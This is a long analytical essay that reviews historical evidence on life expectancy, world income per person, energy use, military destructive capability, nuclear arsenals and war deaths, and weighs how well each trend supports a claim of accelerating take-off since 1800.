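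In 1990, S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, proposed a ceiling on life expectancy of about 85 years. He and his colleagues returned to the question in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century* (2024), using data for 1990 to 2019 from eight long-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the long-lived populations had risen by an average of 6.5 years since 1990, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. That is 0.22 years per year, not far below Oeppen and Vaupel's quarter of a year. The stronger evidence for a slowdown is that every population gained more slowly in the latest decade than in the 1990s, and most gained less than 0.2 years per year, according to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024).

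Olshansky's explanation is that medicine has already prevented most early deaths, so those that remain are mainly due to ageing. He called the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" because treatments that slowed ageing could still raise it. Monaco's life expectancy was just over 86 in 2023, above his 1990 figure, but Monaco is too small and wealthy to be a good guide to what large countries can reach.

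A slower fall in yearly death rates need not mean an equal slowdown in lifespan gains. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, therefore studied birth cohorts, or all the people born in the same year, in 23 high-income countries. A cohort's life expectancy is the average age at which its members die. Calculating it for cohorts that are still alive requires forecasting future deaths, and they compared six methods for doing so.

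Among women born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national average length of life rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Cohort gains are larger than gains in yearly figures because each cohort benefits from improvements throughout its life. For women born between 1939 and 2000, the forecasts put the gain at 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37% to 52% smaller. If the old trend had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average in the leading country, but no cohort born by 2000 reaches that average in the forecasts.

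Forecasters have often been too pessimistic, so the researchers tested five of the methods on women born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans were already known. The errors were smaller than the forecast slowdown, which is the gap between a method's forecast and the old trend. The error was 13% of that gap for the most accurate method, but 79% for one widely used method.

Recorded deaths provide stronger evidence than forecasts. In Switzerland, which often had the highest figure, the average gain fell from 0.52 years per birth year to 0.20. About 70% of that fall came from ages under 20, where the researchers used recorded deaths. More than half came from children under five, whose deaths had become so rare that further declines could add little to the average. Doubling the forecast pace of improvement raised the Swiss gain only to 0.32.

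Andrade and colleagues' result makes a return to the pace of the early twentieth century unlikely, but it does not establish a biological limit. Writing before either of these studies, Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2021) held in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* that life expectancy in the leading countries had risen by almost 2.5 years per decade since 1840. Another reason for optimism is that more people now live long enough to benefit from treatments for old age. At the death rates of 1973, 55% of newborns would reach 65, compared with 77% at the death rates of 2023. A treatment that allowed ten more of every hundred 65-year-olds to reach 80 would therefore help a share of each generation about 40% larger now than in 1973. This is the increasing return in the title of *Reframing the epidemiological transition*. It is still unclear whether such treatments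 will arrive quickly enough to offset the lost gains among children.

Some of the recent slowdown has causes other than ageing. Gains in life expectancy weakened in many but not all high-income countries from about 2012, according to *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities*, which links the continuing stall partly to government austerity. *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries* points to a slower fall in deaths from heart disease and to deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol, known as "deaths of despair". Governments can affect several of these causes, and the countries that avoided the slowdown suggest that a common biological limit did not cause it everywhere.

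The pandemic makes the most recent trend hard to interpret. The World Health Organization's (WHO's) *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts deaths worldwide in 2021 at 17.9% above the expected number. UN DESA puts world life expectancy at 72.6 in 2019, 70.9 at the height of the pandemic and 73.3 in 2024. WHO's own estimates, reported in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026), are 73.4 for 2019 and 73.3 for 2023. The two bodies' figures for 2019 differ by 0.8 years, which is more than either body's estimate has changed since then. Healthy life expectancy, the number of years lived in good health, was still 0.4 years below its 2019 level in 2023.

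The UN projects that world life expectancy will reach 77.4 years in 2054. That would be a gain of about 0.14 years per year, half the pace from 1995 to 2024.

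## Income and energy use per person

Economists usually measure average income by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. They correct it for inflation and for price differences between countries, then express it in dollars of a single year.

The income line on Muehlhauser's chart comes from DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). In 1990 dollars, world income per person stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Growth averaged about 1.6% a year in the second half of the nineteenth century and 2.3% a year in the twentieth, so the doubling time fell from about 42 years to 31. By contrast, the growth rate of record life expectancy fell.

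### The allowance for new goods

DeLong's figures include an adjustment for new products that greatly enlarges the rise. Standard estimates value past production at recent prices but do not account for the many products today that did not exist then. DeLong explained that he would be very unhappy to receive his present income if he could spend it only on things available before 1800, yet the standard method would count him as no worse off.

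He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods. If three-quarters of today's kinds are new, the number has quadrupled, so he multiplied the growth since 1800 by four. He called this step somewhat arbitrary and also published a series without it. In that series, world income per person rose from 722 in 1800 to 6,103 in 2000, an 8.5-fold increase, compared with 33.5-fold in the adjusted series.

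The allowance also affects the date of the bend. DeLong spread it evenly over the two centuries, so it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before. Without it, income grew by about 0.17% a year from 1750 to 1850, with no change at 1800, and growth sped up only after 1850. The sharp bend at 1800 in Muehlhauser's income line therefore comes from the allowance.

It is reasonable to adjust estimates of income growth somewhat for new goods. The economist William Nordhaus argued that standard measures grossly understate growth over the past two centuries because they miss such goods. But people also gained new goods before 1800, including printed books, spectacles and clocks, so adjusting only from 1800 onward exaggerates how much growth sped up around then.

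The early income figures are easy to misread. DeLong's estimate of $195 per person for 1800 is about half the $400 usually taken as subsistence, but only because he marked it down for everything that people in 1800 could not buy.

The choice of series also changes the comparison with health. Life expectancy rose by only a few years in the nineteenth century, while income more than tripled in the series with the allowance and rose by 75% in the series without it. Health lagged behind income in both, but by much less in the series without the allowance.

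AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the series without the allowance and describes DeLong's early income estimates as crude but plausible. When DeLong reprinted the paper, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, with the Washington Center for Equitable Growth in 2014, he wrote that his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

### Comparison with the Maddison Project

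The main alternative to DeLong's estimates comes from the Maddison Project, a group of researchers who extend the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that only these two attempts to estimate long-run world growth came close to best practice. The two are not independent, because DeLong took his figures from 1820 onward from Maddison. He inferred the earlier ones largely from population growth.

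The table compares growth rates calculated from both of DeLong's series with rates from an edition of the Maddison data. Bolt and van Zanden, two of the Maddison project's economic historians, prepared that edition for the OECD.

| Period | DeLong, with new goods | DeLong, without | Maddison Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% (from 1820) |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
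| 1900–1950 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 1950–2000 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

All three columns show much faster growth after 1950 than before 1850. In the Maddison figures, growth accelerated unevenly. It was slower in the half-century of the two world wars than in the previous half-century, and it fell from a post-war peak of 2.9% a year between 1950 and 1970 to 1.7% a year between 1970 and 2000.

World income per person rose 1,271% from 1820 to 2020, according to the latest edition of the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). This is nearly a 14-fold increase, or about 1.3% a year. The centre also reports that some places grew before 1820, but that the world economy accelerated only afterwards.

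The early GDP figures are weak. Bolt and van Zanden grade the data for eight world regions from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (estimates from proxies). For 1820, no region has a grade better than 3, and five have a 4. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), no country had official statistics that fully covered GDP before 1900. For earlier centuries, researchers often infer output from wages and the share of people living in towns. They have filled many gaps this way, and the current edition of Maddison's data has nearly 2,800 figures for years before 1820, up from 158 in the original.

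The choice of prices adds further uncertainty. Researchers estimate how far a dollar went in each country in one benchmark year, then use growth rates to work backwards. If they start from prices in 2011, when oil was expensive, Iraq comes out as the richest country in the world in 1820. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, tested several benchmarks against independent comparisons of income between pairs of countries before 1940. Prices from 1990 fitted best, so they kept the 1990 benchmark for the historical figures and used 2011 prices only for the years after 1990.

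These problems could change a country's rank in 1820 or move the start of world growth by a few decades, but they could hardly remove the rise. World income per person in 1820 comes to about $740 in 1990 prices, roughly twice subsistence. Even if the true figure were double that, income would have risen about sevenfold by 2020.

### When growth began in Britain

Britain has some of the best early records, and historians have used them to date the start of growth earlier. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during the industrial revolution. Slower growth in that period implies more growth before it, because historians work backwards from later income levels that they know better. For example, if income stood at 150 in 1830, it would have been 75 in 1760 with growth of 1% a year, but 106 with growth of 0.5% a year. Britain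 would have needed more growth before 1760 to reach the higher level.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) studies productivity, the output people get from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Income per person can rise without any gain in productivity. For example, real wages in England rose substantially after the Black Death of 1348 and later plagues left about half as many people on the same land.

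To separate the two, Bouscasse and colleagues start from a simple equation for the real wage W:

W = (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α

Here A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers and α measures how strongly crowding on the land holds down wages. It follows that

growth in A ≈ growth in W + α × growth in L

If α is 0.5 and the population doubles, crowding alone would cut wages by 29%. If wages stay the same instead, productivity must have risen by 41%.

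The researchers estimated α from how wages changed when the plague cut the population. They then used wage and population records to calculate productivity for each decade from 1250. England's population fell and recovered between 1300 and 1630, and by the end both population and wages were almost exactly where they had started, so productivity had not grown. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which is possible in this model only if productivity is rising.

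In their full model, English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth of 2% a decade raises productivity by 49% over two centuries, an increase that takes twenty years at 2% a year.

The date when English productivity began to grow, 1600, is firmer than the estimates of how much growth later sped up. One abstract of Bouscasse and colleagues' *When Did Growth Begin?*, reprinted by Marginal Revolution in 2021, put growth at 4% a decade up to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Another draft put it at 3% a decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770. The economic historian Gregory Clark used a different method, based on wages, rents and other payments, and estimated that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it almost doubled between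 1500 and 1850.

The estimated size of the break depends partly on how a model accounts for land. Horses need pasture and firewood needs woodland, but a steam engine can run on coal from a small mine. As production came to rely less on land, population growth did less to hold down wages. When Bouscasse and colleagues leave this change out of their model, productivity appears to jump much more sharply in 1810. When they include it, it explains much of the faster growth in output during the industrial revolution.

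Their results also support a weaker version of the Malthusian account of life before 1800. In their model, doubling real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. English incomes could therefore stay well above subsistence for centuries before population growth brought them back down.

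Other historians find earlier growth in output per person. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that Britain's grew slowly but steadily from 1270. Emanuele Felice, an economic historian quoted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, puts Europe's income per person in 1500 above $1,000, compared with Maddison's $771. If he is right, European incomes grew faster before 1500 and more slowly between 1500 and 1800 than Maddison thought.

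Bolt and van Zanden report that two independent teams found that Chinese income per person fell by about a third in the eighteenth century and changed little in the nineteenth. A world average for 1800 therefore combines England, where productivity had grown slowly for two centuries, with China, one of the largest economies, where income had long been falling.

### Faster world growth and a steady leader

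World income growth can speed up even if no leading country grows faster than before. If one of four equally populous countries with equal incomes grows at 2% a year and the other three don't grow, average income initially grows by 0.5% a year. If the other three later start growing at 2%, average growth rises to 2%, although the first country is growing no faster than it was.

Something like this happened after 1950. The following growth rates come from Bolt and van Zanden's figures:

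| Period | United States | East Asia | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1900 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1950–2000 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2016 | 0.9% | 4.2% | 2.5% |

East Asian income was almost the same in 1950 as in 1820. By 2016 it had risen 14-fold, partly because countries there could adopt techniques that others had already developed. Incomes in South and Southeast Asia also changed little before 1950 and rose more than sixfold afterwards. World growth reached its highest rate in the table after 2000, while US growth fell to its lowest.

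The United States caught up with Britain's income per person in about 1880 and then took the lead. Economists often describe its growth since then as a steady 2% a year or slightly less. Growth looks less steady in the table, partly because of a correction. A detailed comparison for 1907 to 1909 found that Americans were 26% richer than Britons, a bigger lead than Maddison's data had shown. To fit this result, Bolt and van Zanden lowered their estimate of US growth between 1908 and 1950. On Maddison's older figures, growth from 1900 to 1950 was about 1.7% a year, the same as in the late nineteenth century. Our World in Data explains that in the latest edition they changed the British figures for those years and left the American ones unchanged.

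On either set of figures, income in the leading country shows no lasting acceleration since the late nineteenth century. World income grew faster than exponentially from 1850 to 2000, but much of the acceleration came from more countries starting to catch up with the leader. Catching up can raise the world's growth rate only until most countries have done so.

The economist Thomas Philippon doubts that growth in the leading countries is exponential. Economists usually assume that productivity grows by a constant percentage, as it would if each new idea multiplied the value of the old ones. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Philippon compared this assumption with linear growth, in which productivity rises by a constant amount, and found that linear growth better fitted data for 23 countries since 1890. He argued that new ideas add to existing knowledge without multiplying it. If so, the percentage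 growth rate falls even if people keep innovating at the same pace.

US income per person is only a rough check on productivity growth, because it also depends on capital and working hours. It rose from $18,057 in 1960 to $45,886 in 2000, in 2011 prices. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached about $66,600 in 2016; if it had kept rising by the same dollar amount each year, it would have reached about $57,000. Actual income in 2016 was $53,015, so the exponential projection was 26% too high and the linear one 8% too high. However, the 2008 financial crisis would have made almost any forecast from 2000 look optimistic.

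Over a longer period, a single straight line fits poorly. US income rose by about $110 a year between 1870 and 1900 and by about $610 a year between 1950 and 2000. Philippon therefore lets the yearly gain in productivity increase at a few dates, such as around 1930 in the United States, after electricity had spread through industry. This is plausible, but several straight lines, each steeper than the last, can also follow an exponential curve closely. His evidence is therefore strongest for the decades since the Second World War, where he uses a single line for the whole period.

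### How Morris estimated energy use

Morris wanted a measure that would work for both hunter-gatherers and modern cities, so he counted all the energy people obtained in food, fuel and raw materials. He started with rough figures the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 for six kinds of society, then adjusted them using historical records and archaeology. Because recent evidence is better, he began with the present and worked back to 1700. He next estimated energy use in ancient Greece and Rome and at the end of the last ice age, then filled in the gaps.

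For example, he guessed that people in the leading Western region used 32,000 kilocalories each per day in 1700, and argued that this was probably within 10% of the truth. A figure above 35,000 would leave almost no room for the growth of industry and transport before 1800, when he put the total at 38,000. A figure below 30,000 would be hard to reconcile with the expansion of farming, trade and industry since 1400, when he thought people used about 26,000.

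Morris judged energy use before 1800 partly from wages, housing and household goods, which are also evidence of income. His early energy figures are therefore not fully independent of income estimates, though the two can still differ greatly. One estimate of Roman output implies that people in Italy each used about 12,700 kilocalories per working day. Morris settled on 31,000 a day because he thought such estimates left out much of the wood, building material and other goods that Romans used. By his reckoning, Britons in 1800 used only about a quarter more energy per person than Romans had at the height of the empire.

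He covered only the leading region in the East and the leading region in the West at each date because he was comparing the most developed parts of the world. An average for the whole West in 1900 would have mixed industrial England with Russian peasants and Mexican farm labourers, and he would have had to repeat the calculation for every date. The leading Western region was Britain in 1800, the two sides of the North Atlantic in 1900 and the United States in 2000, so the Western series does not follow any one country.

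The twentieth-century rise in the curve would have looked much smaller with Japan in place of the United States. In 2000, Americans used 230,000 kilocalories per person a day, and the Japanese, who represented the East, used 104,000. Japanese energy use per person was 45% of the American level, although income per person was 72%.

Energy use also grew more slowly than figures for coal suggest. Morris broke down his totals for the leading Western region as follows, in kilocalories per person per day:

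| Source | 1800 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 7,000 | 41,000 |
| Food and animal feed | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Wood and other plant material | 25,000 | 43,000 |
| Total | 38,000 | 92,000 |

Fossil fuel use rose almost sixfold, but total energy use rose only 2.4-fold. Some of the coal did work that wood and muscle would otherwise have done. Even in 1900, fossil fuels supplied less than half of the total.

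### World energy use and the plateau in rich countries

World estimates support Muehlhauser's guess that the global curve for energy use bends less sharply than Morris's. These estimates count primary energy, which is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion into electricity or motion. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil reconstructed primary energy use back to 1800, including firewood, and the Energy Institute's statistics cover recent decades. Together they give a world average of roughly 13,000 kilocalories per person per day in 1800, 17,000 in 1900, 27,000 in 1950 and 47,000 in 2000. The average is now a little over 50,000. These figures are in the units Morris used but, unlike his, exclude food.

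World energy use per person grew by about 0.3% a year in the nineteenth century and 1% a year in the twentieth. It hardly changed between about 1980 and 2000, then rose again as China industrialized. It has increased about fourfold since 1800, far less than income has.

Energy use per person has stopped rising in several rich countries. In the US it peaked in the 1970s and is now about a fifth lower. In Britain it has fallen by about two-fifths since then. Income per person more than doubled in both countries between 1970 and 2016, according to Bolt and van Zanden's figures. Their energy intensity (energy used per unit of output) has therefore fallen by more than half.

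Income has grown faster than energy use in rich countries partly because they now import many goods that take a lot of energy to make, so some of their energy use appears in other countries' statistics. Imports cannot explain the world trend, because trade only moves energy use between countries. World income per person rose about 4.5-fold in the twentieth century while energy use per person rose about 2.7-fold, so energy use per unit of income fell by about 40%. It fell because engines, power stations and appliances became more efficient and more spending went on services such as health care and education.

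Greater efficiency also makes primary energy an imperfect measure of what people can do. An LED lamp uses a small fraction of the electricity that an incandescent bulb needs to give the same light. The useful heat, light and motion available to each person may therefore have kept growing after primary energy use levelled off. Morris's energy score counts the energy people take in, so by that measure Americans have become less developed since 2000, even though their incomes have risen.

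Income and energy use rose together most closely in the nineteenth century. British income per person rose 2.3-fold between 1820 and 1900, close to the 2.4-fold rise in energy use that Morris estimated for the leading region from 1800 to 1900. In the twentieth century, US income rose 5.7-fold while energy use in the leading region rose only 2.5-fold. Since the 1970s, income and energy use have moved in opposite directions in the United States and Britain.

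This makes it unlikely that income growth always requires more energy per person. A country may still have to reach a high level of energy use before it can become rich, since no rich country uses as little energy per person as the poorest countries do. Growth in rich countries also slowed after 1970. In western Europe, it fell from about 4% a year between 1950 and 1970 to 1.9% between 1970 and 2016. Higher energy prices may have contributed, but western Europe had also been rebuilding after the war and catching up with the United States, and neither could continue indefinitely.

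## Destructive capability and deaths in war

Military power is the hardest part of the take-off claim to measure, partly because the term covers several things that can change separately. Individual weapons may become more powerful, arsenals may grow, smaller groups may become able to cause mass death, and wars may kill more people.

Destructive capability can grow without a matching rise in deaths, as two attacks in 1945 illustrate. On the night of 9 March, nearly 300 American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people. In August, one aircraft killed a comparable number in Hiroshima with a single bomb about two thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the war.

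### How Morris scored military power

Morris defined war-making capacity as the destructive power available to a society. He started with the number of fighters it could field, then adjusted for the range and force of their weapons, how fast it could move them, and its defences, supplies, morale and leadership. He combined these by judgement rather than by formula, working backwards from the West's 250 points in 2000 and estimating how many times more powerful each century's forces were than the last.

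Armies grew only modestly in the twentieth century. China's army, the largest in 2000, had about twice as many active troops as Russia's, the largest in 1900. Weapons changed much more. A modern assault rifle can fire 700 to 950 rounds a minute, compared with 20 to 30 for a British rifle of 1895, and no country had military aircraft in 1900. Morris chose a ratio of 50 to 1 between the West's war-making capacity in 2000 and in 1900, which gave it scores of 250 and 5, but he called the ratio "no more than a guesstimate".

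For the nineteenth century he chose 10 to 1, which gave a score of 0.5 in 1800. Infantry in the Napoleonic Wars fired about four inaccurate shots a minute. In one eighteenth-century exercise, fewer than half the musketeers hit a target 30 metres wide from 60 metres away.

Whether growth accelerated after 1900 depends on these guesses. Morris's ratios imply growth of 2.3% a year in the nineteenth century and 4% in the twentieth. But he thought the nineteenth-century ratio could easily have been 20 to 1, and that 25 to 1 was a reasonable value for the twentieth. With those ratios, growth would have been 3% a year and then 3.3%, with almost no acceleration. The rise itself is much more certain, because even the lowest ratios he considered make the West 250 times as powerful in 2000 as in 1800.

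Scoring military capability requires judgement even when the records are good. Morris had detailed figures for American and Chinese forces in 2000, and he scored the United States 20 times as high as China. The wargame designer James Dunnigan had scored the same two countries on land and at sea, and his scores gave the United States a lead of only between three and five to one, depending on how Morris combined them. Dunnigan gave more weight to troop numbers and less to advanced weapons than Morris did.

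The scores also provide little information about nuclear weapons. By 1966 one Soviet missile could carry a warhead with more than 30 times the explosive force of all the bombs that the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in three years. A score based on explosive force alone would therefore have risen far more than fiftyfold in the twentieth century. Morris scored 1900 and 2000 but no year in between, so his series cannot show whether military power jumped in 1945 or fell after the Cold War.

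The Western score for military power was almost the same in 1500 as in 1 CE, then roughly quadrupled by 1800. Firearms improved, and states learned to raise and supply much larger forces. France could muster at most 50,000 troops in 1500, but 400,000 in 1700. Western military power was therefore growing for three centuries before world life expectancy began its rapid rise.

These larger armies are a problem for Muehlhauser's use of the score as a stand-in for technological power. It works reasonably well for the twentieth century, but much of the score's earlier rise came from better taxation and organization. A society with a high score could do great damage and probably had advanced technology, but it did not necessarily do more harm.

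### Dupuy's index of weapons

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy directed a 1964 study for the US Army that tried to rate the lethality of weapons. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017) describes the study as part of a research programme on tactical nuclear weapons. Dupuy rated each weapon on factors such as range, accuracy, reliability and the number of people one strike could hit, then multiplied the ratings together. A sword scored 20 and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb 661,500,000, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *This Is the Deadliest Weapon in History* (2023).

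In Dupuy's revised list, published in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980), an eighteenth-century field gun scored 940 for lethality, a French field gun of 1897 about 387,000, and a 20-kiloton atomic bomb about 49 million. By this index, field guns became roughly 400 times as lethal over the nineteenth century, and the atomic bomb was about 130 times as lethal as the French gun. But Morris thought military power grew much more in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. Dupuy scored individual weapons, while military power also depends on how well an army moves, feeds and commands its soldiers.

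Dupuy's scores also assume that targets stand packed together, but the Dupuy Institute says armies responded to more lethal weapons by spreading out. Dupuy estimated that 100,000 soldiers occupied about 1 square kilometre in ancient battles, 20 in the Napoleonic Wars, 250 in the First World War and 3,000 in the Second. If a field gun becomes 400 times as lethal against a packed crowd, but its targets spread over 12.5 times the area, it becomes only 32 times as lethal against the dispersed army.

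Soldiers spread out so effectively that battles became less deadly for them. According to records of battles from 1600 to 1982, the share of troops killed or wounded fell steadily. Civilians in cities could not spread out in the same way, and bombers and nuclear missiles made them much easier to attack.

### The nuclear record

The United States had about 200 nuclear weapons by 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). By 1953 both countries had developed hydrogen bombs, roughly 1,000 times as powerful as the earlier fission weapons. The largest bomb anyone has tested, a Soviet device of at least 50 megatons, exploded in 1961. It was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which had a yield of 0.015 megatons. (A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.)

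Arsenals grew almost as fast. Johnston (2005), in *Nuclear Weapon Milestones (Part 2)*, estimated that the total yield of the world's weapons rose from 347 megatons in June 1954 to 18,600 in October 1962, doubling about every 17 months. Total yield peaked at 27,000 megatons in about 1974. If it had kept doubling at the earlier pace, it would have exceeded 4 million megatons by then.

Total yield is a poor guide to how much an arsenal could destroy, because the blast from a large bomb wastes much of its energy on a small area. The radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb eight times as powerful destroys everything within twice the distance, and therefore four times the area. Analysts adjust for this by converting yields into equivalent megatons. For a warhead with a yield Y of up to one megaton, the usual formula is

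equivalent megatons = Y^(2/3)

Five 0.2-megaton warheads can destroy about 1.7 times the area that a single one-megaton warhead can, although their total yield is the same. This is one reason countries could reduce the total yield of their arsenals without becoming less able to destroy cities. More accurate missiles also reduced the need for very large warheads. The average yield of American warheads fell from over one megaton at its peak to just over 0.2 megatons in the 1990s, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997).

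Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025) uses equivalent megatons and includes only strategic warheads that missiles, bombers and submarines could carry in one strike. Strategic warheads are those meant for targets away from the battlefield, such as bases and industry. That series, along with counts of warheads and estimates of total yield, gives several different dates for the peak of the arms race:

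| Measure | Peak | Later figure | Source for the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total yield, United States | Around 1960 | About 10% of the peak by 1993 | US Department of Energy |
| Total yield, world | 27,000 megatons, around 1974 | 10,000 megatons in 2005 | Johnston |
| Deliverable in a first strike, world | Over 15,000 equivalent megatons, early 1980s | Over 2,500 by 2010 | Our World in Data |
| Number of warheads, world | About 70,300 in 1986 | About 12,187 in January 2026 | Federation of American Scientists |

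The American figures come from the Department of Energy fact sheet *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), and the figures for first strikes come from Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. The warhead counts come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues for the Federation of American Scientists. Governments keep most of the underlying numbers secret, so the estimates are rough. For 2005, Johnston's count of 30,500 warheads is about 10% higher than the Carnegie Endowment's.

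At their peak, the weapons deliverable in a first strike could have destroyed more than 40% of the world's urban land, compared with almost 7% at the end of the series. Our World in Data compares the peak to more than a million Hiroshima bombs, but this treats equivalent megatons as ordinary megatons. By the formula above, the Hiroshima bomb counts as about 0.06 equivalent megatons, so the peak corresponds to about 250,000 such bombs.

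The record since 1945 is therefore one enormous jump, about two decades of very rapid growth and then a partial decline. An exponential curve describes only the early part. A logistic curve fits somewhat better up to the 1980s, but it levels off at a ceiling and doesn't capture the later decline. Arsenals stopped growing because governments saw little use for more weapons and later agreed to cut them, not because of a physical limit.

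Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, and the number of usable weapons is now rising. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts military stockpiles at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that this number rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. The total, including retired warheads, is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled each year.

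China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and is adding more, but Russia and the United States still hold 83% of the world's usable stockpile. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Governments could also reverse some of the earlier cuts. The United States alone stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

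### Deaths compared with capability

Deaths in war, as a share of world population, have not risen in step with destructive capability. The Second World War killed more people than any earlier war, but several earlier conflicts killed a larger share of the people then alive. Muehlhauser estimated the share of world population lost in the deadliest catastrophes of recorded history. The table lists the wars and political upheavals among them with the clearest start and end dates. The last column divides each estimate by the length of the event.

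| Event | Years (CE) | World population lost | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin dynasty, China | 9–24 | 5.3% | 0.35% |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 5.6% | 0.70% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% | 0.45% |
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty | 1635–1662 | 4.6% | 0.17% |
| Taiping Rebellion, China | 1850–1864 | 1.6% | 0.11% |
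| First World War | 1914–1918 | 0.8% | 0.20% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% | 0.48% |

Genghis Khan's armies killed more than three times as large a share of humanity as the Second World War did, although Morris's score for the leading societies was at least 50 times higher by the 1940s. The yearly death rates were similar because the Second World War lasted only six years. Modern weapons may therefore have made killing faster without increasing the total share killed.

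Disease could kill as many people as the deadliest conquests. Muehlhauser estimated that the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's population and the 1918 influenza pandemic 3.3%, about four times the toll of the First World War. Hunger and disease also caused many of the deaths in the wars, and both depend on harvests, medicine and government as well as on weapons.

The early figures are very uncertain. A widely quoted toll for the An Lushan Rebellion, 36 million, is about a sixth of the world's population at the time and three times Muehlhauser's estimate. It is based on a drop in the population recorded by the Chinese census, but the rebellion also disrupted the government's ability to count people. Estimates for the Second World War also vary. Muehlhauser found a median of 50 million deaths in one collection of historians' estimates, which would be about 2.2% of world population rather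 than 2.9%.

The most powerful weapons have caused a small part of all war deaths. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Since then, governments have built more than 120,000 nuclear warheads and used none of them in war. They have come close to using them more than a dozen times, according to Our World in Data, so luck may partly explain why they have not.

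### Whether war is declining

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run, and that war has become much less deadly since 1945. By his figures, yearly battle deaths per 100,000 people worldwide fell from almost 300 in the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. Great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Pinker attributed the decline to trade, democracy, international organizations and changing attitudes to violence, among other causes.

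Nobody seriously disputes that the rate of battle deaths fell after 1950. The disagreement is about whether the risk of a very large war fell too. This is hard to tell because a few enormous wars account for most deaths. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He found that the deadlier wars followed a power law, in which

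chance that a war kills at least x people ∝ x^(−0.53)

When x is multiplied by ten, the chance of a war at least that deadly is multiplied by 10^(−0.53), or about 0.3. A few decades of data may not include one of the worst wars, so they give a less reliable average than they would for most everyday quantities, such as height, where values ten times the average never occur.

Clauset then simulated many histories in which the frequency and severity of wars never changed. Long quiet periods like the one after 1945 appeared often enough that the real one was not clearly unusual. The postwar quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be strong statistical evidence of a change.

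*On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, also found no trend in the time between large wars over the past 2,000 years. Wars that killed at least ten million people came, on average, more than a century apart. If such wars happen at random once a century on average, the chance of 80 years without one is about 45%. Cirillo and Taleb also estimated that the average death toll of wars is considerably higher than the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to include enough of the worst wars. Their method accounted for the fact that no war can kill more people than are alive, and they tested how much errors in the old death tolls could change the results.

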